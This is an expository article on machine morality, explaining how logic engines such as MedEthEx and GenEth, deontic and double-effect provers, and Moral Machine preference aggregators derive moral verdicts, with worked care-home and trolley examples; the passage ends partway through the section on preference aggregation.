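# Logic engines, preference aggregators and language models as approaches to machine morality, and the objection that they model the wrong part of moral cognition

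## Moral judgement, moral behaviour and what machine morality tries to build

Machine morality is the project of building computer systems that make or model moral judgements. It is also called machine ethics, artificial morality or computational morality. Wallach (2007) listed these names in *Implementing moral decision making faculties in computers and robots*, when engineers had only a few experiments under way. The systems discussed here fall into three families. Logic engines derive moral verdicts from rules or principles written in a formal language. Preference aggregators learn many people's choices and combine them into one decision. Large language models learn statistical patterns from large amounts of text and produce judgements on situations described in words.

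Suppose a robot in a care home brings a patient her evening tablet and she says she doesn't want it. The robot can accept the refusal, offer the tablet again in an hour, or call a nurse. Logic engines, preference aggregators and language models each need something different before they can choose between these options.

The closest existing logic engine is MedEthEx, a program from 2006 that advises healthcare workers. *Computational Machine Ethics*, a survey by Zhong, Song and colleagues (2025), describes how it works. The program is based on four principles of medical ethics: respect the patient's autonomy, do good, avoid harm, and be just. Each is a prima facie duty, which holds unless a weightier duty overrides it in a particular case. The program takes as input an estimate of how strongly each option satisfies or violates each duty. In the tablet example, accepting the refusal would score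 high on autonomy and lower on doing good; how much lower would depend on what the tablet is for. The program then gives the most appropriate option, with an explanation that draws on cases an ethicist has already settled.

A preference aggregator needs choices from many people. The best-known data come from the Moral Machine, a website that gathered over 40 million decisions about unavoidable accidents with self-driving cars. In 2018, Ritesh Noothigattu and colleagues used these data to model each person's preferences, then combined the individual models into one collective model. An equivalent for the care home would take in thousands of choices between pairs of outcomes (one patient skips a heart tablet, another swallows one after ten minutes of nagging), along with the features of the options currently available. It would return the option that the collective model ranks highest, without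 giving reasons.

A language model can judge an act from a one-sentence description. Delphi, which Liwei Jiang and colleagues built in 2021, takes a typed description such as "ignoring a patient's refusal to take her medicine" and returns a short verdict, a yes or no, or a comparison between two acts. A current chat model can take a page of detail about the patient and add several paragraphs of justification. In all three designs, the system receives a description of the refusal that somebody has prepared, as duty scores, a list of features or prose.

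### Judgement, reasoning, behaviour and inference

A moral judgement is the verdict that an act, person or policy is right, wrong, permitted or required. Moral reasoning is the conscious weighing of reasons for or against such a verdict. Moral behaviour is what someone does when something moral is at stake, whatever they judge or say.

Moral judgement and moral behaviour can easily differ. Suppose a nurse, chatting over coffee, says that a competent patient may refuse a tablet. Her reasons are consent and how little one missed dose usually matters. At the end of a double shift, with six people still waiting, she tells a woman who refuses a tablet to stop fussing and holds out the cup. Her judgement hasn't changed and her reasons are as good as they were, so a system that predicted her judgement perfectly would still have got her behaviour wrong. Researchers who study language models have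 begun to respect this difference. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), treats the probing of moral judgement and the step from judgement to moral behaviour under separate headings.

For machines, *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* (Baum and Slavkovik, 2025) divides the work into three stages. *Moral evaluation* identifies the morally relevant features of each option and compares the options on them. *Moral assessment* sorts the options into permissible, impermissible and obligatory. *Moral decision* selects an option and carries it out. The care robot would first register that one option respects her refusal and another protects her heart, then rule out forcing the tablet on her, and then perhaps fetch the nurse. Baum and Slavkovik describe moral judgements as typically the outcome of moral reasoning. Psychologists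 dispute whether that is true of people, but a verdict can be called a "judgement" whether or not anyone reasoned their way to it.

Symbolic inference is narrower than any of this. It means deriving a conclusion by applying explicit rules to explicit representations. Both the rules and the representations must be explicit, or else everything a computer does would qualify. A representation is explicit when separate items that a person can inspect stand for the parts of the situation, such as the patient, the tablet and the refusal. A rule is explicit when the system stores it apart from any single case, a person can read it, and the system uses it in reaching the conclusion. A practical test is whether someone can delete the rule "a competent patient's refusal is binding" and work out, from the remaining rules alone, which verdicts will change. This is possible with a logic engine. Zhong and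 colleagues describe the logic-based method in these terms, with builders translating ethical principles into a formal representation and an automated reasoning process then working out which action the principles permit.

A system that takes in and produces words may not be doing symbolic inference. Words are symbols, but they don't show what happens between input and output. In a neural network (the kind of program that underlies a language model), learning adjusts millions or billions of numerical weights, none of which need correspond to a rule. Stated reasons don't settle the question either. A *reason-generating procedure*, which is any procedure that takes a described situation and returns a verdict with a stated justification, might reach its verdict some other way and compose the justification afterwards. Preference aggregators are harder to classify, because the step that merges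 people's preferences does follow an explicit rule, but that rule covers only how to combine preferences and contains nothing about patients or refusals.

### Kinds of machine and ways of building them

The most widely used classification of moral machines comes from a philosopher at Dartmouth College. Moor, in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, distinguished:

- **Ethical impact agents**, whose actions have good or bad consequences, intended or not. A digital watch is one if it gets its owner to appointments on time.
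- **Implicit ethical agents**, which have safety or honesty in their design. A cash machine checks the balance and hands out the right amount.
- **Explicit ethical agents**, which can identify and process ethical information about a variety of situations and work out a reasonable answer when principles conflict.
- **Full ethical agents**, which can do the same and also have consciousness, free will and intentionality (mental states that are about something). Normal adult humans are the standard example.

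A pill dispenser that will not release a second dose within four hours is an implicit ethical agent. A robot that weighs a patient's refusal against her health would be an explicit one, which in Moor's phrase acts "from" ethics and not merely "according to" it. Moor thought builders should aim for explicit agents because implicit agency was not enough and full agency was too much to hope for.

The boundaries between Moor's four levels are less sharp than the list suggests. Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, grants that the difference between implicit and explicit agents may sometimes be one of degree. Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020), in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, object that Moor never defines a moral agent and that the four levels don't help anyone tell systems apart technically. Language models are also hard to classify. They look like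 explicit agents on Moor's wording, because they process ethical information about almost any situation and he expressly allowed that a machine might acquire ethical insight through neural net training. Tolmeijer and colleagues restate the category as covering machines whose normative premises can be found directly in their programming or reasoning process. Whether language models fit that definition depends on what goes on inside them, which is much harder to establish.

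Builders also differ over where a machine's ethics should come from. In *top-down* design they write a program that applies an ethical theory or a set of rules. In *bottom-up* design they have a program learn from examples of human judgement or conduct, much as a young child learns what is acceptable without being taught a theory. The distinction goes back to Allen, Smit and Wallach, who also pointed out in *Artificial Morality* that different strategies call for different criteria of success. Logic engines are mostly top-down, while preference aggregators and language models are mostly bottom-up. Hybrids are common. In MedEthEx, for example, the designers supplied the four duties and the program learned from an ethicist's verdicts how to weigh them.

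Zhong and colleagues classify the literature by the source of a system's ethical guidance, the method by which it reaches a decision, and the evaluation of the result. Of the works they examined that draw on rules or consequences, about 70% use a top-down method, and of those that draw on datasets or examples, about 80% use a bottom-up one. Nearly half of the top-down papers contain no evaluation, often because nobody finished building the system. Most bottom-up papers do contain one, and it generally measures agreement with human opinion. Any comparison between the two approaches therefore starts from uneven evidence. The survey covers a representative selection, and Zhong and colleagues admit that some of the sorting is subjective, but subjective sorting is unlikely to explain so large a gap in evaluation.

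Top-down builders need a moral theory to start from, and three are common. Consequentialists judge an act by its consequences; utilitarians, the best-known group, favour the act that produces the greatest net well-being for everyone it affects. Deontologists hold that an act is right if it conforms to the relevant moral rules or duties, and some duties bind only particular people, as a parent's duties to a child do. Virtue ethicists begin with character and ask what a person with virtues such as justice, courage or temperance would do. Faced with the untouched tablet, a utilitarian weighs the likely benefit against the likely distress, a deontologist asks whether anyone has the right to override her, and a virtue ethicist asks how a patient and honest carer would respond, which is the hardest of the three approaches to program.

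### What the builders are after

Builders of machine morality systems state at least four aims. A system can do well on one and fail another, so a single standard of success does not fit all of this work.

Some want to *predict human judgements*, and they measure success only by the rate of agreement with people. This aim dominates the testing of language models. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) notes that most assessment still consists of matching a model's outputs to human survey data. In one part of *Morality is Contextual* (2025), for example, language models given only a prompt had to place morally relevant actions in one of three categories. Their average rates of agreement with people were generally between 0.44 and 0.46, where random guessing would give about 0.33. The models included the small Llama 8B and the larger Qwen 80B, so these figures don't show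 how well the strongest models of late 2026 would do.

Others want machines that *act acceptably*. In *Why Machine Ethics?*, Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006) set aside whether a machine is "genuinely" moral and ask how it could behave as if it were. Their example is a driverless train. If the train's computer knows that five workers are on one track and a child is on the other, somebody has to decide what it will do with that information.

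A third aim is to *advise people*, which can require much less of the machine. Truth-Teller, a program from 1994, compares two dilemmas about whether to tell the truth and lists the reasons they share. SIROCCO, from 2003, retrieves codes of conduct and past cases relevant to a question in engineering ethics. As Zhong and colleagues point out, neither program reaches an ethical conclusion, leaving that to the user.

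The last aim is to *learn about human morality*. Allen and colleagues call the attempt to build moral machines "an exercise in self-understanding", and Moor expected that programming abstract ideas would refine them. Writing a theory as code may well expose gaps in it, but the claim that the code resembles human moral cognition is a separate one that needs evidence from psychology.

The four aims can be divided into *descriptive* aims, which are to reproduce how people judge or act, and *normative* aims, which are to judge or act well. Prediction is descriptive, acting and advising are normative, and learning about morality can be either. Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021) observe that the word "values" obscures this difference because it can refer to what people happen to prefer or to ethical principles that one could reasonably defend.

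Critics of a system need to specify which aim they are judging it against. Suppose that hurried nurses override patients' refusals more often than rested ones. A descriptive model that leaves out hurry will mispredict what the nurses do, but a care robot that leaves it out may be a better carer as a result. The objection that people don't work like that is therefore a serious one against the model, but so far gives no reason to fault the robot. Similarly, a model that accurately reproduces a common prejudice has succeeded as a description, though the same output would be a fault in an adviser.

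Tests can also mix up the two standards. Allen and colleagues discuss a Moral Turing Test, in which a judge reads paired descriptions of what a human and a machine did and tries to pick out the machine. If the judge succeeds more often than chance, the machine fails. They concede that being indistinguishable from humans might be too low a standard. A machine that behaved noticeably better than humans would also fail. Delphi ran into a similar difficulty. Its builders trained it on ordinary people's judgements, which are a descriptive source. Zhong and colleagues summarise the case of critics who objected to using such a model normatively, an objection that a high score for agreement with people's judgements doesn't answer.

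Psychology may still matter to those with a normative aim. Some philosophers say that bringing it in confuses the ethics people have with the ethics they should have. Allen and colleagues reply that this prejudges the open question of how far good moral judgement depends on having the right emotional reactions. If it depends on them heavily, a machine without them or a functional equivalent may act badly as well as differently from us.

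The objection to logic engines, preference aggregators and language models draws on both aims. According to the objection, all three treat a moral judgement as something to infer from a description by manipulating symbols, so they model the part of moral cognition that produces verdicts and reasons. On this view, that is the wrong part to model, because people's behaviour depends largely on context-sensitive processes, whose moral output changes with features of the situation, such as hurry or the presence of other people, often without the person noticing.

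## How logic engines derive a verdict from duties and rules

Logic engines are the plainest example of symbolic inference in machine morality, and the best-known line of them starts from a gap in medical ethics. When a patient refuses a tablet, respect for autonomy can conflict with doing good, and *Weighted Assumption Based Argumentation to reason about ethical principles and actions* (2025) points out that the four principles of medical ethics prescribe no unique way to resolve such a conflict. Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, proposed to infer the missing priorities from cases that ethicists find clear.

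MedEthEx did this for one type of dilemma. A patient has refused a treatment, and the care worker must either try again to change the patient's mind or accept the decision. Three of the four duties are relevant to the choice (justice is not). *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) counts 18 possible combinations of scores. From just four of these, each labelled with an ethicist's verdict, the program learned a principle that decided every case of this type. The principle is that the care worker should challenge the patient's decision if it is less than fully autonomous and accepting it would either violate the duty to avoid harm or severely violate the duty to do good.

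### From scores to a principle

MedEthEx took its duties and their scales as given. Anderson and Anderson (2014) describe a successor, GenEth, that builds both from scratch in a dialogue with an ethicist. The ethicist names the features that matter morally, such as harm or respect for autonomy, and rates how far each option has them. Each feature creates a duty to maximise or minimise it. In its calculations, GenEth represents each option solely as a list of integers, one per duty, positive where the option satisfies the duty and negative where it violates it.

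Suppose a robot reminds a patient to take her tablet and she refuses. She will come to harm without it, and the robot can notify a nurse or say nothing. Notifying scores +1 on avoiding harm and −1 on respecting autonomy, while saying nothing scores the reverse. GenEth learns from the differences between the two options' scores. Here, notifying minus saying nothing gives +2 for avoiding harm and −2 for respecting autonomy. The table shows the results of the same subtraction for three versions of the case.

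| If she misses the tablet | Avoiding harm | Benefit | Autonomy | Ethicist's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She comes to harm | +2 | 0 | −2 | Notify |
| She is a little less comfortable | 0 | +2 | −2 | Say nothing |
| Debilitating symptoms continue | 0 | +4 | −2 | Notify |

The ethicist first gave relief from debilitating symptoms the same benefit score as a little comfort, so two cases had identical score differences but opposite verdicts. GenEth detects such contradictions and prompts the ethicist to change a verdict, add a feature or widen a scale. In this case, the ethicist widened the benefit scale to run from −2 to +2.

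The learning method is inductive logic programming, in which a program searches for a rule in logical form that fits a set of labelled examples. For each case GenEth also creates a mirror image, with the signs reversed, as an example of a wrong answer. It begins with the most permissive principle possible, on which any option counts as preferable to any other, and writes it as a minimum for each difference. It then raises the minimums step by step until no wrong answer passes. If this shuts out a right answer, the program opens an alternative clause for that answer and repeats the process. From the three cases it arrives at a principle with three clauses, where Δ stands for one option's score minus the other's:

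Δharm avoidance ≥ 1, **or** Δbenefit ≥ 3, **or** (Δharm avoidance ≥ −1 **and** Δbenefit ≥ −3 **and** Δautonomy ≥ −1)

An option is preferable if it meets any clause. If the patient would come to harm, notifying has +2 on avoiding harm, above the minimum of 1. If her symptoms would continue, it has +4 on benefit, above the minimum of 3. If only a little comfort is at stake, its +2 on benefit is too small, and its −2 on autonomy fails the combined clause. In that case, saying nothing has 0 on avoiding harm, −2 on benefit and +2 on autonomy, which meets all three parts of the combined clause, so the robot says nothing.

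A principle learned in this way also gives what Anderson and Anderson call provisional verdicts on cases nobody entered. Some of these are right. In assisted driving, for example, a principle that GenEth had learned from two cases already gave the ethicist's answer for a driver speeding to hospital with a passenger. But a new case can also show that a duty is missing. When a patient wouldn't respond to the robot at all, the scores were the same as in the comfort case, but the right answer was to fetch the nurse. The ethicist resolved this contradiction by adding a duty to maintain interaction.

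Simple weights of 4 for harm, 3 for autonomy and 2 for benefit would produce the same verdicts in the table's three cases, but Anderson and Anderson report a proof that weights of this kind can't capture how duties interact in general. They also value clauses because a user can trace each one back to the cases that produced it. If the robot calls the nurse about the debilitating symptoms, its explanation is the benefit clause and the case behind it. *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* (2020) adds that inductive logic programming needs far fewer examples than statistical learning, which suits a field where agreed verdicts are scarce.

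The same kind of principle can control a machine as well as advise a person. The Andersons' elder-care robot scores each possible next action, such as recharging, reminding or notifying, ranks them by the learned principle and performs the highest-ranked one. It repeats this about ten times a second.

### How far ethicists agree with the program

Anderson and Anderson tested GenEth with an Ethical Turing Test they devised, which compares the program's answers with those of ethicists. They gave five ethicists 28 multiple-choice dilemmas about medication reminders, reconsidering treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. The ethicists' answers matched the program's 123 times out of 140, or 88%. On every dilemma, at least three of the five agreed with the program.

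The test's design inflates this result somewhat. One of the five ethicists worked on the project and agreed with the program every time; without that person, the figure is 95 out of 112, or 85%. About 60% of the questions also came from the cases GenEth had learned from. Its principle was built to fit those cases, so the answers to these questions show only that other ethicists share the verdicts it was given. This agreement matters because the whole method depends on a consensus, but only about 11 questions tested whether the principle extends to new cases. Disagreement was greatest over whether to press a patient to reconsider treatment, the dilemma that MedEthEx had started from.

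In 2018, Hooker and Kim's *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics* criticized the Andersons directly, objecting that GenEth and similar systems have no source of moral knowledge except ethicists' intuitions. Experiments show that morally irrelevant cues can sway intuitions, and Hooker and Kim argue that professionals' intuitions are no better than anyone else's. Their evidence for this is indirect, since the review they cite compares ethicists' beliefs with their conduct. They also find it odd to train a driverless car's ethics on human reactions when people build such cars because human drivers make mistakes.

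The Andersons hold that machines shouldn't decide where ethicists disagree. Hooker and Kim reply that a machine may be unable to avoid deciding, because doing nothing is also a choice. In their contribution to *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (2019), the Andersons say that it is unfair to reject the whole field over a few extreme dilemmas, and that people may find it easier to agree on how machines should treat them than on how to treat one another. Their argument seems plausible for a medication robot but is less convincing for driverless cars, which could face a contested dilemma at any junction.

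Hooker and Kim also object to how GenEth scores autonomy. If a company could please 10,000 shareholders by getting an innocent manager sent to prison, they argue, GenEth would have to score the violation of her autonomy at −10,001 to forbid it, although −2 would be enough if there were one shareholder. They assume that the program adds up the scores. But the principle it learns is a set of minimums, and a clause can require that autonomy not fall below a certain level, however large the benefit. Someone would still have to enter a case that teaches the program this requirement.

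Their argument about the medicine case is stronger. They say that calling the nurse may go against the patient's wishes but doesn't violate her autonomy, because it doesn't interfere with anything she plans to do. If they are right, the −2 for autonomy in the comfort case becomes 0, and the learned principle can no longer rank the options. Notifying (0, +2, 0) and saying nothing (0, −2, 0) both meet the combined clause, so the program treats them as equal, even though notifying now does some good without violating any duty. Two careful readings of "autonomy" thus lead to different outputs from the same facts, and the logic provides no way to choose between the readings.

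Hooker and Kim instead derive rules by testing whether an agent's reasons are consistent. A thief who takes a watch because nobody is guarding it must suppose that everyone with the same reasons would do the same. The shop would then lock up its watches, and the thief's reason would disappear. Hooker and Kim write this test in formal logic and claim that it removes the reliance on intuition, though they acknowledge that people still have to supply the reasons and the facts.

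### Obligation and permission as operators

GenEth compares options by score. Other logic engines reason about what someone must or may do, using a *deontic logic* of the kind that Georg Henrik von Wright introduced in 1951. Its basic operator is O, for obligation. If *p* stands for "the robot records the dose", then O*p* means that the robot ought to record it. The logic defines permission in terms of obligation. P*p* means that the robot may record the dose, and it abbreviates ¬O¬*p*, which says that the robot has no obligation not to record it. O¬*p* means that the robot is forbidden to record it.

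A standard axiom of the system is O(*p* → *q*) → (O*p* → O*q*). For example, if it ought to be the case that the robot makes a record if it gives a tablet, and it ought to give the tablet, then it ought to make the record. Another axiom, O*p* → P*p*, means that whatever is obligatory is also permitted. Logicians usually interpret these formulas using a set of acceptable worlds. O*p* is true if *p* holds in all of them, and P*p* is true if *p* holds in at least one.

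A *theorem prover* is a program that searches for a chain of valid steps from premises to a target statement. For example, it can derive O¬*force* from the rule "if the patient is competent and refuses, then O¬*force*" and the facts that she is competent and has refused. To determine whether forcing the tablet on her is permitted, the prover expands P*force* into ¬O¬*force*, which contradicts the O¬*force* it has derived. It therefore returns "not permitted", and a user can inspect every step behind that answer.

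Prima facie duties often conflict, however, and plain obligations are poorly suited to representing these conflicts. If a programmer enters both "the nurse ought to treat" and "the nurse ought not to treat", the axiom linking obligation to permission makes the two premises contradictory, and in classical logic anything follows from a contradiction. One remedy is a two-place operator, O(*q*/*p*), which means that *q* is obligatory given *p*. It can also express duties that arise when another duty is breached. For example, the robot ought to bring the tablet at eight, and given that it has failed to, it ought to tell the nurse.

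It is unclear how logic can derive commands at all, because a valid proof passes truth from premises to conclusion, and a command such as "love your neighbour" seems to be neither true nor false. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (Stenseke, 2023) traces this puzzle to Jørgen Jørgensen in 1937. It describes one way round it, input/output logic, which treats norms as devices that take in facts and put out obligations. Agents can comply with such norms or violate them, and the norms don't need to be true or false. For people who build logic engines, the puzzle has mostly meant choosing between competing logics, and experiments with language models show that this choice affects results.

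### Double effect as a program

The doctrine of double effect has its roots in Catholic theology and governs acts with both good and bad effects. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, turned it into a program, partly because experiments had found that people's choices in such dilemmas tend to follow it. Their formal language combines the event calculus, a notation for which facts hold at which times and what changes them, with operators for obligation, knowledge, belief and intention. An action passes if it meets four conditions up to a chosen time horizon:

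- The prover cannot derive that the action is forbidden.
- The good effects outweigh the bad ones by more than a set threshold.
- The agent intends at least one good effect and no bad effect.
- No bad effect is a means to a good one.

They left out a fifth condition, that the agent would rather not have to act at all, because it requires reasoning about situations that don't exist.

The condition on means is the hardest to program. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord test for it by deleting from the description every formula that mentions anything involved in the bad effect. If the good effect no longer follows, the bad effect was a means to it; otherwise it was a side effect.

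They tested the program on two trolley cases. In both, a runaway trolley is heading for two people who cannot move in time. In the switch case, the agent can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the push case, the agent can shove that person in front of the trolley, which stops it and kills him. Each death counts −1 and the threshold is 0.5. Either action results in one death instead of two, a gain of 1 on a simple count, so both exceed the threshold. No prohibition on either action follows from the premises. The agent has an explicit obligation to save the two people. The prover derives from this an intention to save them, but no intention to kill the third.

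Only the condition on means separates the switch case from the push case. If every formula that mentions the person killed is deleted from the switch case, the trolley still runs down the side track and the two people survive, so his death was a side effect. If the same formulas are deleted from the push case, nothing stops the trolley and the two people die, so his death was a means to saving them. The program therefore permits the switch and rejects the push. Each computation took about a second or less.

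Govindarajulu and Bringsjord call their definition of means "far from perfect" because it fails when both effects involve the same object. This could have serious consequences in hospitals, where doctors use the doctrine of double effect to justify treatments with unwanted side effects. Suppose a painkiller relieves a patient's pain but also makes her drowsy. Deleting every formula that mentions the patient removes her relief along with her drowsiness, so the test counts the drowsiness as a means to the relief, and the doctrine forbids the drug.

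The program also needs access to the agent's intentions. If two driverless cars each hit a dog to spare a person, but one had learned to like killing dogs, only the other would pass the test. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord hope to apply their test to systems of any design, including neural networks, but concede that it cannot verify a system whose intentions nobody can read.

*Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (Dennis and Fisher, 2024) describes a simulated smart home run by a different version of the doctrine. When there was a fire at night, the home could turn on the lights, announce an evacuation, do both or do neither. Getting people to safety was worth +10, and having the lights on was worth −1 because it used electricity. The home did not evacuate people. They needed the lights to see their way out, so a bad effect (the lights being on) was a means to a good one, which the doctrine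 forbids however small the bad effect is.

Every line of that model looked reasonable, but its builders still did not foresee the result. Dennis and Fisher conclude that approval by the people affected does not guarantee that a set of rules will do what those people expect. The builders couldn't agree on a repair at first. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating the electricity as a later consequence of the lights, which removes it from the chain leading to safety. This repair works because someone already knew that the right answer was to evacuate.

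But a logic engine's readable rules also make such errors easier to catch. Dennis and Fisher report using a program to check a robot that ranked its tasks by Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. The program went through every combination of rankings for two or three tasks and confirmed that the robot broke a lower law only when all other options broke a higher one. The check covered how the laws were implemented, not whether they were the right laws.

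### Conclusions that new facts can withdraw

In classical logic, adding premises never removes a conclusion. If "she refused" and "a refusal is binding" imply "the robot must not press her", they still imply it if we add that she has a fever of 40 degrees and thinks the nurse is her sister. This is why people complain that rules are too rigid for moral life. *Non-monotonic* logics, as Tolmeijer and colleagues define them, allow a system to revise a conclusion when a conflict arises, for instance because of new information.

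Logic engines usually use a rule with an "unless" in it. For example, a patient's refusal is binding unless the program can derive that she isn't competent. The program doesn't first have to prove that she is competent, so from the refusal alone it concludes that the robot must not press her to take a drug. When her fever and confusion are recorded, it can derive that she isn't competent, and it withdraws that conclusion. If the nurse then finds a statement refusing the same drug that the patient signed while she was well, a further rule can restore the conclusion.

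*Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics* (2022) cites two proposals for applying such logics to ethics. Jean-Gabriel Ganascia used non-monotonic reasoning to resolve conflicts between ethical rules. Limarga, Pagnucco, Song and Nayak combined non-monotonic reasoning with the situation calculus, which John McCarthy introduced. *Current and Future Challenges in Knowledge Representation and Reasoning* (2023) describes the situation calculus as a first-order language for modelling actions and their effects. The combination suits machine morality because facts change as agents act. Before the nurse takes the patient's temperature, her refusal stands, but it may not stand in the situation that results.

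Other researchers have used answer set programming, which is based on non-monotonic logic, to formalise whole ethical theories. *Towards Ethical Machines Via Logic Programming* (2019) describes a project that covered Aristotle's rules, Kant's categorical imperative and Benjamin Constant's objection to Kant's absolute ban on lying. According to the same survey, another such framework has the practical drawback that someone must write a separate program for each case.

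Logicians answer the charge of rigidity with non-monotonic logic, which is a good answer for relevant context. A conclusion can depend on competence, consent, an earlier promise or anything else that a rule mentions. But somebody has to write the exception in advance. The robot reconsiders when it learns of the fever because a rule connects fever with competence. If the patient has just lost her husband and no rule mentions grief, the robot's conclusion stays the same. Irrelevant context, such as the nurse's hurry, also has no effect unless a programmer deliberately includes it.

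### Language models joined to provers

Translating each situation into formulas by hand is slow, but language models now do it quickly. *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI* (Farjami, Redondi and Valentino, January 2026) combines language models with a theorem prover and measures how much the choice of logic matters. Each of its 103 test cases, 47 of which concern bioethics, has premises, a conclusion and an explanation that is supposed to lead from the premises to the conclusion.

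The language model translates all three parts into formulas and sketches a proof. Software checks that the formulas are well formed and that the premises don't contradict one another, since any conclusion would follow from contradictory premises. The prover Isabelle/HOL then tries to derive the conclusion. If it fails, the language model receives the point of failure, revises the explanation and tries again, up to three times.

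Farjami and colleagues ran this with four logics. First-order logic handles "all", "some", "and" and "not" but has no operator for obligation, so even the step from "you are obliged to submit the assignment" to "you are permitted to submit it" needs an extra axiom. KD is the deontic logic with O and P described above. DDLE and the Carmo–Jones logic both have conditional obligations, and the latter also separates what ideally ought to happen from what ought to happen now that someone has broken a rule. The results for GPT-4o were:

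| Logic | Explanations proved | Average revisions per proof | Seconds per proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-order | 39.8% | 0.83 | 104 |
| KD | 77.7% | 0.60 | 59 |
| DDLE | 51.5% | 0.64 | 65 |
| Carmo–Jones | 74.8% | 0.71 | 50 |

DeepSeek's model did about as well with first-order logic (42.7%) and KD (76.7%) but less well with Carmo–Jones (61.2%). First-order logic worked best for common-sense reasoning and led to fewer malformed formulas, while the deontic logics did better on ethics. Both language models were well behind the leading ones when the paper appeared, so current models may make fewer translation errors.

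One case shows how a proof can depend on a rule that the language model adds. A patient with a high fever refuses a simple treatment that would save his life, and the conclusion to prove is that you ought to treat him. According to the explanation, his refusal would normally be a reason to hold back, but he is too confused for it to express an autonomous decision, so only the reason to treat him remains. Non-monotonic logics can withdraw a reason in this way, but none of the four logics is built to do so. Three failed to prove the conclusion. Carmo–Jones succeeded after the language model added a sentence to the explanation stating that the obligation to provide life-saving treatment takes precedence when a refusal isn't autonomous.

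The language model supplied that added sentence, which settles the moral question. The prover certified that the conclusion follows from the original premises together with the new one. It did not check whether the new premise is true or whether the formulas faithfully express the original English. The conclusion was also fixed in advance, so the system only had to find a justification for it. Farjami and colleagues say they make no claim about how the cases ought to come out. Their pipeline can show that an argument is valid, which is useful for an adviser whose users want to see the reasoning, but we learn little from it about how a person or machine arrived at the judgement.

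### Supplied priorities and the cost of computing

In all of these systems, people or language models decide much before any inference starts. An ethicist rates the benefit of a tablet at 1 or 2, and in the medicine case that rating alone determines whether the robot calls the nurse. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord set the threshold at 0.5 and wrote in the obligation to save the two people, although they would have preferred the agent to derive it from more basic premises. Stenseke points out a further difficulty: words such as "generous" or "selfish" both describe and evaluate, so whoever decides that an act was selfish has already partly judged it. Language models can now pick out the relevant features from a text, as they do in some models of human judgement, but then the language model is making these decisions before inference starts.

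Priorities between principles pose the same problem. Richter, a critic of machine morality, complains that such systems leave the priority of their rules unexplained. GenEth partly meets this objection because it learns priorities from cases and can cite the case behind each clause, but it cannot explain why the ethicist decided the case that way. This gap may be tolerable if the aim is normative, since a hospital could reasonably adopt priorities that its ethics committee has debated and published. As a description of moral cognition, however, GenEth leaves out the reasons for the ethicist's decision, which most need explaining.

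Even with agreed features and priorities, the computation may take too long. Computer scientists call a problem *tractable* if the time needed to solve it grows no faster than some fixed power of its size. Stenseke uses a salad bar to illustrate an intractable problem. If ingredients can clash, finding the best salad means comparing whole combinations rather than rating each ingredient separately. With 30 ingredients there are about 1.07 billion combinations, which would take 34 years to check at one per second. A care robot deciding which of 30 tasks to do on a shift has the same number of combinations to compare if the tasks affect one another.

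Deontic logics have a version of this problem. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine, for every formula of first-order logic, whether it is valid. Standard modal logics, such as KD, do have such a procedure, but deciding validity in them is thought to be intractable in general. Stenseke also reports that adding common knowledge, where everyone knows that everyone knows something, makes the problem harder, and that no general procedure exists for one fragment of a logic of agency used in deontic reasoning.

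These are worst-case results. The trolley cases, with fewer than 40 formulas each, ran in about a second, and Stenseke points out that engineers verify software using logics with equally bad worst cases. He finds similar limits for systems that calculate consequences or learn from examples, and suggests that people face them too. He concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible and that moral rules may serve best as shortcuts for agents with limited time.

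Builders can avoid intractability by using a simpler language. In 2013, Guido Governatori and colleagues produced a deontic logic that allows exceptions and distinguishes explicit permission from the mere absence of a prohibition. It remains tractable because it uses only simple statements, their negations, and obligations or permissions attached to them. It cannot express "every patient" or "some nurse", so a programmer who wants a ward robot to respect every patient's refusal would have to write a separate rule for each patient.

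## How preference aggregators turn many people's choices into one decision

Logic engines get their priorities from a few experts, and the Andersons want machines to stay out of cases where those experts disagree. Preference aggregators are meant for those cases. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues argue in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017) that a machine can decide without agreed principles if it learns what many people prefer and then holds something like a vote.

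### The Moral Machine data

The Moral Machine website shows visitors a self-driving car whose brakes have failed. The car can spare either of two groups of characters, but only by killing the other. In one dilemma, a group of pedestrians crossing on a green light includes a female doctor and a cat, and the group inside the car includes a male executive, an elderly couple and a girl. Visitors choose what they would want the car to do in 13 dilemmas per session.

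The data describe each outcome with 22 features. One records whether the victims are passengers or pedestrians, another whether they are crossing legally, and the other 20 count the characters of each type, such as pregnant women, male athletes or dogs. Noothigattu and colleagues added the total number of characters as a 23rd. Some dilemmas isolate one contrast, such as old against young, and others mix the characters at random.

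The voting system used 18,254,285 of the decisions people made on the site, an average of about 14 from each of 1,303,778 people. These decisions were about cartoon figures, and people may choose differently when the stakes are real. Researchers have since given language models the same kind of dilemma.

### Four steps from choices to a decision

Collecting the choices is the first step. In the second, a program fits a separate model to each voter. The model is a vector *b*, which is a list of weights, one per feature. An outcome's utility for that voter is the sum of its features multiplied by their weights, plus some random noise, because people don't always answer the same question in the same way. If *x* and *y* are the feature lists of two outcomes, the probability that the voter chooses *x* is

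P(*x* over *y*) = Φ(*b* · (*x* − *y*))

Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. If the two outcomes have equal utility, the probability is Φ(0), or 50%. If the utility of *x* is higher by 1, the probability is Φ(1), or about 84%. The program picks the weights that make the voter's actual choices most probable.

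The third step averages all the voters' vectors into one. The program does this in advance because there is no time to run 1.3 million models after a car's brakes fail. The fourth step applies a voting rule to the car's options, using only the averaged model. Noothigattu and colleagues reserve this step for emergencies in which every technical solution has failed and the law doesn't determine what the car should do.

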